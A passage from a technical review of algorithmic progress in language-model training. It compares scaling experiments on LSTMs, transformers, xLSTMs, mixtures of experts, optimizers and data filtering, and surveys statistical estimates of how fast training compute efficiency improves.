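Ablations can overstate each part's contribution if the parts depend on one another. Suppose two components do nothing alone but together halve the compute needed. Removing either one doubles the compute, so separate ablations give a factor of 2 for each. Multiplying these factors suggests a gain of 4, but the two components together reduce compute only by a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in the Model T.

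The size of the shortfall depends on whether the gains are measured from fitted curves or from individual training runs. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from the fitted curves. Individual runs give 2.7 for the four changes together, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 for the step from the LSTM. When the models and gains are this small, the method of measurement can affect the result as much as the components do.

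To compare these results with historical estimates, the team included rough figures from the literature: 2 for the mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9, these give about 76. Even on generous estimates, then, the known improvements give less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, and a much larger total requires gains that grow with scale.

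### Compute-dependent methods in small transformers

Sanderson and colleagues used the training compute reported in the 2017 paper to estimate the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times, an estimate with the weaknesses already described. Their own experiments tested whether later changes to the transformer behave differently at two model sizes, and did not include LSTMs. They used nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of a GPT-2-style network.

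The small version had about 50 million parameters and the large one about 110 million. Each trained for 50,000 steps on web text. The gain is the number of steps the plain network took, divided by the number the changed network took to reach the plain network's final loss. If the changed network never reached that loss, the researchers used its own best loss as the target.

| Change | Loss, 50M | Gain, 50M | Loss, 110M | Gain, 110M |
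|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1.00 | 3.542 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 3.725 | 1.84 | 3.498 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position markers | 3.725 | 1.87 | 3.398 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization, rotary markers and FlashAttention | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |

The team had classed two methods as compute-dependent: multi-query attention (Shazeer's 2019 scheme of shared keys and values) and sparse attention. Their reported gains moved in the expected direction, but neither method showed a benefit even in the large network.

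However, the table's losses and gains contradict each other. In the large network, both methods ended with a lower loss than the plain network, so they must have reached its final loss within 50,000 steps. By the team's definition, their gains should then be at least 1. Either the losses or the gains are wrong. If the losses are right, sparse attention gave the worst result in the small network but was the second-best single change in the large one, which would be much stronger evidence for scale dependence than the team claims.

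The supposedly compute-independent methods did not give constant gains either. Their combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the network roughly doubled in size, although two sizes are too few to distinguish a trend from chance differences in tuning. In these tests, unlike those of Gundlach and colleagues, the product of the separate gains was close to the combined gain (3.65 against 3.48 in the small network).

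### Progress measured against a moving gap

When a gain depends on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which old algorithm is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that all have a mixture of experts and differ only in compute. They assume that the mixture of experts gives a gain of 2 at every scale.

Measured against an LSTM, the series improves by about 63% a year. Measured against a dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters for every token, it does not improve at all. With their exponents, a yearly rate of 63% corresponds to compute growing about 3.5 times a year. Starting from an arbitrary gain of 1,000, the two measures run like this:

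| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 43 | 4,330 | 2 |

Nobody invents anything between year 0 and year 3. The third column rises because an LSTM would fall further behind at each new level of compute. That column measures how much compute a company saves by not using LSTMs, while the fourth measures how much better its method is than the obvious alternative today. The 63% yearly gain comes from growth in compute rather than new research, so it would drop to zero if compute stopped growing.

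The column is flat only if the gain from mixture of experts is assumed to be the same at every scale. Forethought argues that this gain also grows with scale. If so, the series would show some progress against a dense transformer too, but the rate would still depend on which model is used as the reference.

### How much the LSTM result can bear

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule. The extrapolated total relies on the LSTM's curve holding up to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 500 million times as much compute. The transformer's curve has to be extrapolated by a factor of about 65,000.

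Within the range that the team tested, the transformer's gain grows only modestly, roughly doubling as the loss falls from 5.3 to about 4.8, the fitted curves' estimate for the largest LSTM. By this estimate, even the 29-fold gain would require an LSTM somewhat larger than any they trained.

To test how much the total depends on the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% either way, a change of only about 0.0065. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured and changed only the slope from there, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the constant A alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test overstates the uncertainty because it also changes losses that the team had measured, but the first gives a reasonable picture of how precisely the experiment determines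 the total.

The published margin of error on the LSTM's exponent, 0.001, measures how closely the points lie to the fitted line. It doesn't account for the possibility that better settings would have produced a different line. Other groups using similar methods have published exponents close to 0.093 for transformers, but the team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so there is no comparable check on the LSTM's 0.067.

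Using a single layer is another weakness. The team also tried two layers, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent, and this is consistent with earlier research on small LSTMs. But the best depth changes with size. Google's translation system used stacks of eight LSTM layers with residual connections, and Droppo and Elibol found that speech LSTMs did best with one layer for every 256 units of width. At 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-layer recipe implies a layer about 230,000 units wide. Under the speech rule, an LSTM with the same number of parameters would have more than 90 layers, each about 24,000 units wide. Nobody knows how well that network would perform, but it is closer to what an engineer would build.

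The vocabulary makes the problem worse. Each network stores a table with one list of numbers for each of its 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM, which was 384 units wide, this table takes up 19.3 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, more than half the parameters are in the layers. So the LSTM's curve mostly shows the effect of widening the table. The recurrent layer would have more parameters than the table only at widths above about 6,300, and the LSTM's exponent there could be higher or lower than 0.067.

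The training setup probably hurt the LSTM, because its error signal travelled back through at most 32 tokens, whereas the transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens in a passage. But longer passages would probably have widened the transformer's lead, since Kaplan and colleagues found that the LSTM's weakness was on later tokens.

The totals changed little when the team assumed loss floors from 1.6 to 2.2, and separate fits for each design put the floor near 1.9 every time. Droppo and Elibol also found a single floor for both designs in speech. These results favour a real difference in exponents over LSTMs levelling off at a higher loss. The support from text is weak, though, because the lowest loss in the experiment was around 4, and a curve that ends there gives little evidence of where it would flatten out.

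These experiments make it likely that the transformer's gain over an old-style LSTM grows with compute, particularly since the speech and text results agree. The total of 3,360 is much less certain, because a figure ten times larger or seven times smaller would fit the same measurements at 10^16 FLOP.

### A recurrent network that keeps up

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a recurrent network, the xLSTM, that doesn't seem to fall behind at large scale. This suggests that recurrence itself did not cause the shallow slope. The xLSTM is a redesign of the LSTM by the company NXAI and a group in Linz that includes Sepp Hochreiter, the LSTM's co-inventor. Several of the group work at NXAI.

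Their study is far larger than the one by Gundlach and colleagues. It covers 672 training runs, 292 with transformers and 380 with xLSTMs. The models have between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the runs use up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Both designs were trained on the same data with the same recipe, and most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens. At every level of compute, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

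The slopes were nearly equal. At about 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer, and the two were even closer at higher ratios. (These fits leave out the floor, so the exponents are not comparable with 0.067 and 0.093.) The transformer's curve was slightly steeper at each of the five ratios where the team fitted both, which, taken literally, would mean that the xLSTM's lead slowly shrinks. But the difference may come entirely from leaving out the floor, which makes the design with the lower loss look flatter because the part of its loss that can still fall is a smaller share of the total.

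The xLSTM's advantage comes mainly from needing less computation, which grows in proportion to the length of the passage rather than with its square. The same amount of compute can therefore train a larger xLSTM than transformer on about as many tokens. When Beck and colleagues compared the best models at each amount of compute by number of parameters, the results for both designs fell close to a single line, so the xLSTM does not appear to get more out of each parameter. Its advantage grew with passage length, so it would presumably be smaller on the short passages that Gundlach and colleagues used.

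This also suggests why the lead might narrow in very large networks. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention over 8,192 tokens increases the computation in a network 1,024 units wide by about two-thirds, but in one 4,096 units wide by only a sixth. If passages stay the same length, the saving shrinks as networks get wider.

The result calls for caution, partly because Beck and colleagues compared against a plain transformer of the Llama 2 type, without a mixture of experts or a blend of attention and recurrence. They measured loss and speed but did not test the models on tasks, and a fixed-size memory might hurt most on tasks that require finding an exact detail in a long text. The group also has an obvious interest in the result. But these limitations do not explain the lead, which the group found across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute, using hundreds of runs.

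### What the redesign changed

The xLSTM in this study differs from the LSTM of 1997 in a way that matters for the argument. In the old design, the gates at each step depend on the network's output at the step before, which is why the steps have to run in sequence. In mLSTM, the recurrent cell that Beck and colleagues used throughout, the gates depend only on the current input. The computer can calculate all of them at once, and what remains is a chain of multiplications and additions. If u is the new content that a step lets in, two steps in a row are

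c(1) = f(1) × c(0) + u(1)

c(2) = f(2) × c(1) + u(2)

Substituting the first into the second gives

c(2) = f(2) × f(1) × c(0) + [f(2) × u(1) + u(2)]

Neither the product of the two gates nor the bracket depends on c(0), the memory's starting content, so the computer can calculate both before it has c(0). It can do the same for longer stretches in parallel and then join the results. In training, the xLSTM processes chunks of 64 tokens this way. Its memory is much larger than a classic LSTM's because each memory cell is a table built from keys and values, much like the fast-weight networks of the 1990s. Around its recurrent layers, it has the same kind of feedforward layers as a transformer.

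A recurrent network can keep gates that depend on the previous output and still train in parallel. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, treat the states at all positions as the unknowns in one large system of equations, with one equation per token. They solve it with Newton's method. The computer guesses every state at once, replaces the equations with straight-line approximations around the guess, solves those in parallel, and repeats from the improved guess. Three rounds were enough in all their cases. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, each round needs about 10 sequential stages, compared with 1,024 for step-by-step processing. Their implementation ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step one, and they trained LSTM-style networks with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

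Danieli and colleagues tested a modified LSTM. The straight-line approximation needs a table showing how each number in the state affects every number one step later. For a state of 4,096 numbers, that is about 17 million entries per token, and combining two such tables takes tens of billions of multiplications. They made the method practical by redefining the LSTM so that the tables have a much simpler structure. They also compared networks of equal size, which doesn't account for the extra arithmetic their method requires.

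These results support recurrence in general, but not the LSTM that transformers replaced. They also make the earlier experiments harder to interpret. The LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues lacked attention, but it also had a single layer, a small memory and no feedforward layers. The xLSTM changes the last three, still lacks attention, and scales about as well as a transformer. The transformer's steeper slope may therefore come from depth, memory size or the surrounding layers. An experiment could separate their effects by adding them to an old LSTM one at a time, at several sizes, and parallel training now makes this much faster than it would have been in 2017.

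## Controlled experiments: other algorithms at small and large scale

The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, but this is not typical of new algorithms. When researchers compared other methods at several sizes, they found that some gains grew, some held steady and some shrank. The gains from new optimizers at first seemed to shrink, but later work traced much of the decline to badly chosen settings.

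### Mixtures of experts: a growing gain

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a mixture of experts halves the compute needed at every scale. Two groups that measured the saving found that it was larger and grew with scale.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 networks whose expert layers held 64 times as many parameters as they used for any one token. They also varied the size of the experts. A layer with 64 experts that uses one per token can become a layer with 512 smaller experts that uses eight per token. The arithmetic stays nearly the same, but the network can combine experts in many more ways. The laws they fitted were

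mixture: loss = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

dense: loss = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127

where N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and G is how many pieces each full-size expert was cut into. According to these laws, a mixture trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much, and the gain passes 40 above 10^25 FLOP. So it takes about 100,000 times more compute to double the gain. The figure for 10^25 FLOP is also a long extrapolation, since the largest mixture in the experiments used about 86 million parameters per token and can't have taken more than about 7 × 10^19 FLOP.

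In 2022 Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that dense networks would eventually overtake mixtures. Krajewski and colleagues blame the design of that experiment, which trained networks of every size on the same 130 billion tokens. That was far too little text for the largest networks, and mixtures need longer training to show their advantage. Whether a gain grows or shrinks with scale can therefore depend on what the experimenters hold fixed.

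For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They varied the share of experts active for each token from 100% down to 0.8%, and a smaller share gave a lower loss at every compute budget. With 3.1% of experts active, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP, 4.6 at 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22.

The last figure lies beyond the range of the fit, so they tested it by training a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture reached a slightly lower loss with a seventh of the compute, but its parameters needed almost three times as much memory. This is only one comparison, though few extrapolations in this field get even that.

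At 10^20 FLOP the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about four, and Forethought leaves open which growth rate is right. A small difference in scaling exponents is enough to produce either rate. In the formula of Tian and colleagues, the gain rises by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute, which would follow if the mixture's exponent were 0.055 and the dense model's 0.050. Those exponents would be hard to tell apart over a narrow range of sizes. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyses when extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants instead of its exponents.

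The growth affects the totals in the LSTM experiments. If the gain from a mixture of experts at 2023 budgets is 7 rather than 2, and the gains multiply, the estimate of 3,360 by Gundlach and colleagues becomes about 12,000.

### Vision transformers: better with more images

In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into small square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. They compared this vision transformer with a convolutional network of similar speed on random samples from a collection of 300 million images. The transformer did much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. Their largest model, trained on the full collection, reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a large convolutional network trained on the same images. It took about a quarter of the chip time to train.

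Convolution looks like the rigid method in the curve-fitting example, since it does better when examples are scarce, but later work found that it didn't level off on very large datasets as that method would. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind trained modern convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. The networks reached 90.4% on ImageNet, roughly level with vision transformers that had used similar compute. The 2020 result therefore shows that the transformer gained more from extra data than the convolutional networks of the time, but some of that lead came from how those networks were designed and trained. The redesigned xLSTM raises the same problem for comparisons with old LSTMs.

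### Components with roughly constant gains

Changes to normalization, activation functions and position markers seem to give modest gains that depend little on scale. The best evidence is the nearly parallel curves that Gundlach and colleagues found for early-style and modern transformers.

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated some of these gains from older papers. An LSTM with layer normalization needed 60% as many training steps as one without it, a gain of 1.67. A 65-million-parameter network with rotary position markers, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys, did about as well as a 110-million-parameter network without them, a gain of 1.7. The team's own experiments on small transformers gave gains in roughly the same range. These figures come from different networks, tasks and decades, so they do not form a scaling curve.

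An algorithm's speedup in training time can grow with scale even when its gain in FLOP stays constant. In the same experiments, FlashAttention barely changed the number of steps needed, but it shortened training from 106 minutes to 83 in the small network (a speedup of about 1.3) and from 484 to 320 in the large one (about 1.5).

### Optimizers: a gain that seemed to shrink

The usual optimizer, or update rule, is AdamW, which sets a step size for each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat the weights of a layer as a table and account for how its entries vary together. A table of gradients can be broken down into independent directions, each with its own strength. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 get steps of about the same size.

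Developers of new optimizers often reported halving the compute needed for training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the AdamW baselines were badly tuned. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. They compared eleven optimizers on networks with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, adjusting one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. For each result, they calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match it.

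The best new optimizers had a gain of up to 1.4 on the smallest networks but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. The fitted curves predicted that AdamW would be slightly better than Muon at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter. But for a network of fixed size, the gain rose with the amount of training text, so whether extra compute lowers or raises the gain could depend on whether it goes to a bigger network or more text.

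Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, reported a steady gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted both the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, as the networks grew wider. Without these adjustments the gain quickly disappeared. When they gave Muon the adjustments that suit AdamW, the gain fell below 1.1 at the largest size.

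Weight decay probably explains much of the disagreement. For Muon, Wen and colleagues had treated the learning rate as the only setting that needed to change with scale. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) say that the gains shrink under the standard constant weight decay. When they instead fixed the overall size of each weight table and of each update to it, Muon achieved a speedup of 20% to 30% over versions with weight decay, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

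In larger tests at NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues also found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, on models with up to 72 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026). Both optimizers still worked well with batches of 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Large batches let more chips work on each step, so this advantage matters most to companies with very large clusters. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the developers of the Chinese models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon.

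The gain in hours is less certain. Muon's usual five rounds of matrix multiplication add a fraction of roughly

5 × width / batch size in tokens

to the arithmetic of training, which is only 2% for a width of 4,096 and a batch of a million tokens. In practice the cost can be much higher, because the optimizer also has to gather each weight table from several chips, and small multiplications use a chip poorly. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps in image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But during much of training, AdamW reached the same loss sooner by the clock at all four sizes. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that a standard version of Muon took up more than half the training time in small networks. Measured in hours, Muon won on images and AdamW on text.

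The evidence now suggests that these optimizers give a modest gain, which researchers can preserve in larger networks with the right settings and which may increase with very large batches. It no longer supports a general rule that the optimizers stop helping as networks grow.

### Data filtering: a shrinking gain

Developers of language models usually discard most of the text they collect from the web. This filtering helps when compute is scarce, because the limited training is done on better text. As compute grows, training has to repeat the filtered text more times, and each repetition improves the model less.

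*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that, for models trained on captioned images, keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best in the shortest training runs, and keeping 40% worked worst. With 20 times as much training, this order was reversed.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether training text needs filtering. They took 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of them. They then trained networks of several sizes for longer and longer. As compute grew, the unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. It did best only in networks with at least 330 million parameters. In a 15-million-parameter network, it never matched most of the filtered versions.

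The group also tested deliberately bad text by adding documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. Small networks got worse, but with enough training, a 330-million-parameter network did better on most of these mixtures than on the original text alone. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "Paris" and "France" are related. The researchers expect false statements to do more damage, because a model trained on many statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that error.

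For the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered data will beat using one common filter at about 10^30 FLOP, around 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. One of the two assumptions behind the estimate is a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, which implies a network of about 17 trillion parameters reading the whole collection about 40 times. This is a very large extrapolation, because the largest collection in their experiments had 10 billion tokens. They also tested only dense transformers, without synthetic data or later stages of training. For now, their result is a reason to filter less strictly as compute grows, but companies still have good reason to filter.

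### Seven years of recipes and datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 compared progress in data with progress in models. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small networks with all 49 combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and included changes to optimizers, normalization, activation functions and position markers. They compared the networks' scores on ten fairly easy tests because losses on different datasets are not comparable.

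At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 data gave a gain of 12 over the 2019 data, while the 2025 recipe gave a gain of only 3.7 over the 2019 recipe. The sum of a fixed effect for the data and a fixed effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of good data did not seem to depend on using a particular recipe.

The compute gains from the 2025 recipe and data still do not multiply. Their product is about 44-fold, but the published rate for both together, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the transformer.

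The ratio of data gains to model gains also depends on the tests and the size of the networks. The tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Networks trained on the Pile, which includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse on them than networks trained on the 2019 dataset, but a programming test might have ranked the two datasets differently. If filtering matters less in large networks, the twelvefold gain from data might also be smaller in them.

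The researchers suggest that the model changes mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become impractically slow. Better normalization and starting values prevent some of these failures, and FlashAttention saves memory and time. The gain from such a change may be only 1 in a small test, where the old recipe works just as well, but it has no finite value if the old recipe fails completely in a large run.

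This would be an extreme form of scale dependence, which loss curves from small runs can't reveal. It is plausible, and engineers had practical reasons to adopt these changes. But the experiment included no large runs, so it doesn't show how many of the changes a large run needs.

### Reinforcement learning: curves with different ceilings

Forethought knows of no work that gives a clean curve of gain against compute for reinforcement learning on language models. The gain is hard to isolate because this training comes last, after several other stages that also affect the result. Its greatest value may also lie in tasks unlike those used in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. Reinforcement learning needs some early successes, which is a reason to expect its gains to depend on scale, and Forethought mentions reports that small models level off far below larger ones.

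The closest thing to a scaling law comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments in 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate:

success rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is.

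A better method can raise the ceiling or reach the same ceiling sooner. Suppose two methods start at 20% and have a B of 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 55% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 65% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours, the quick method leads by 37.5% to 29%. They tie at 9,500 hours, and after 32,000 hours the slow method leads by 60% to 54%. The quick method can never reach 60%, so for that target the slow method's compute-equivalent gain is unlimited.

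Khatri and colleagues found both types of improvement in practice. Some choices changed the ceiling, while many others mainly changed how fast the model approached it, and some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. They also predicted the course of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. These curves show what happens when a given model gets more reinforcement learning compute. They don't show how the gain from a method changes with the compute used in earlier training, which is the comparison needed to test the success threshold.

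### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers guard against misleading small tests by training each method at a series of sizes, often called a ladder, and fitting a curve to the results. The curve is useful only if the settings are good at every size. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% error in the loss changes the estimated compute by about 40%. That change is as large as the gain they measured for Muon.

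Searching for the best settings at the largest size would take too much compute, so researchers estimate them from smaller runs, for example by fitting a formula. Tian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size at compute budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. In their formulas for mixtures of experts, the learning rate roughly halves and the batch size grows about fivefold for every hundredfold increase in compute. Wen and colleagues checked their formulas for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

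The other approach derives the settings from the mathematics of the network. The best-known method, the maximal update parametrization (μP), requires each training step to change a layer's outputs by about the same amount in a narrow network as in a wide one. AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. Each output adds up the effects of all its inputs, and the weight changes tend to push it in the same direction. In a layer four times as wide, the output would change about four times as much, so the learning rate must be a quarter as large. Muon already limits the overall effect of an update, so for a square weight table its learning rate should stay the same. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon would make the wider layer's updates four times too small.

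Qiu and colleagues found that μP worked much better than leaving the settings unchanged, but not perfectly. The theory describes infinitely wide networks, and in real, finite networks the best learning rate still drifted for some optimizers. They recommend further checks when the width grows more than tenfold.

Researchers can also test a fitted curve on runs left out of the fit. When Krajewski and colleagues left out the 20% of models with the lowest loss, the formula barely changed and its typical error was 0.019. At a loss of about 2.5, that error corresponds to a difference of about 15% in compute. This is much smaller than a 20-fold gain from a mixture of experts, but large enough to hide a 1.1-fold gain from an optimizer.

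Even a well-tuned comparison of optimizers can mislead if the runs stop early. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as it falls. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs, each with a learning-rate schedule planned for its own length.

### How often small-scale rankings fail

In 2022 Tay and colleagues compared ten network designs, including transformers and several proposed replacements, over a wide range of sizes. The standard transformer improved most reliably with scale, although it was not the best at every size. The study is good evidence that the ranking of designs can change with scale, but it did not establish how often this happens in general.

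In the 2025 project DataDecide, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their colleagues trained models of various sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. For about 80% of pairs of datasets, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many of the mistakes were presumably between datasets of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

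The same project tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several small sizes. For the same compute, none led to better choices of dataset than simply ranking the datasets at one size. Ranking at one size works well if most of the curves are roughly parallel, as they apparently were for these datasets over a fairly small increase in scale. It would not have worked for the unfiltered web text of Mohri and colleagues, which came last in small runs and first in large ones. No comparable failure rate exists for new architectures or reinforcement learning methods, since few groups can afford to train dozens of them at a large size to find out how many small tests were wrong.

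## Statistical studies of published models

Controlled experiments have mostly used models far smaller than the ones companies release. In statistical studies, researchers instead collect published models for which they know the training compute, the release date and some measure of performance, then work out how quickly the compute needed for a fixed performance has fallen. For example, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

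There are two main ways to estimate how the compute needed for a given level of performance has changed over time. One is to choose a level of performance, mark every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through the marks. The other is to fit a formula relating performance, compute and date to all the models at once.

### The reference estimate

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses a formula. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their colleagues gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They took the form of the Chinchilla law and assumed that every parameter and every training token becomes more useful by a constant factor each year:

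loss = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, t is the time in years, and p and q are the rates of progress. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the total rate of progress is p + q. If parameters became 1.2 times as useful each year and tokens 2.25 times, a developer could reach the same loss each year with 2.7 times less compute than the year before.

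The study estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Of about 90 variants of the formula, the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold.

The researchers call this extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Small differences in the rate also compound. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while the ends of the confidence interval give about 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

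Over the same period, the compute used for training grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for a little under two-thirds of the combined growth, and algorithms for the rest. The team also used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This assigned 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The share for algorithms was 41% between a recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but only 7% between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. All these figures count better training text under "algorithms" because the formula does not separate the two.

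### Newer estimates

Tests of language models often become too easy within a year or two, which makes it difficult to compare models over longer periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They rated each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50% on a test when the two ratings are equal. Epoch AI's capability index uses this method.

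To estimate progress, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at four sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

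Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, drew one line for each of 12 levels of performance, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

These figures describe how fast other developers catch up once someone has reached a capability. Followers can train on the first model's output, and the first model may have used more compute than it needed. One of Scher's checks compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series. The newer one, which came 7.5 months later, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it generated so much more text while reasoning that it cost more to run, which training compute doesn't measure.

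Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that such a wide spread of slopes suggested the method was unreliable. Shah also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell from about 60 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the second objection. Their forecasts for the following year were not far apart, at 20-fold and 13-fold.

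In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess was that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This includes progress in the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Ho was uneasy about the estimate. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different.

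The latest comparison, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), combines several estimates into a rate for the compute used to run models rather than to train them. It gives half the weight to the falling price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and the other half to three estimates based on training. The combined rate is about 2.5-fold a year.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
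|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, overall view | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli, running models | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The rows cover different years and different kinds of progress, so the spread partly reflects real differences. But policy writers have to choose from these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. Over five years, 3-fold annual progress compounds to about 240-fold, and 60-fold annual progress to nearly 800 million-fold.

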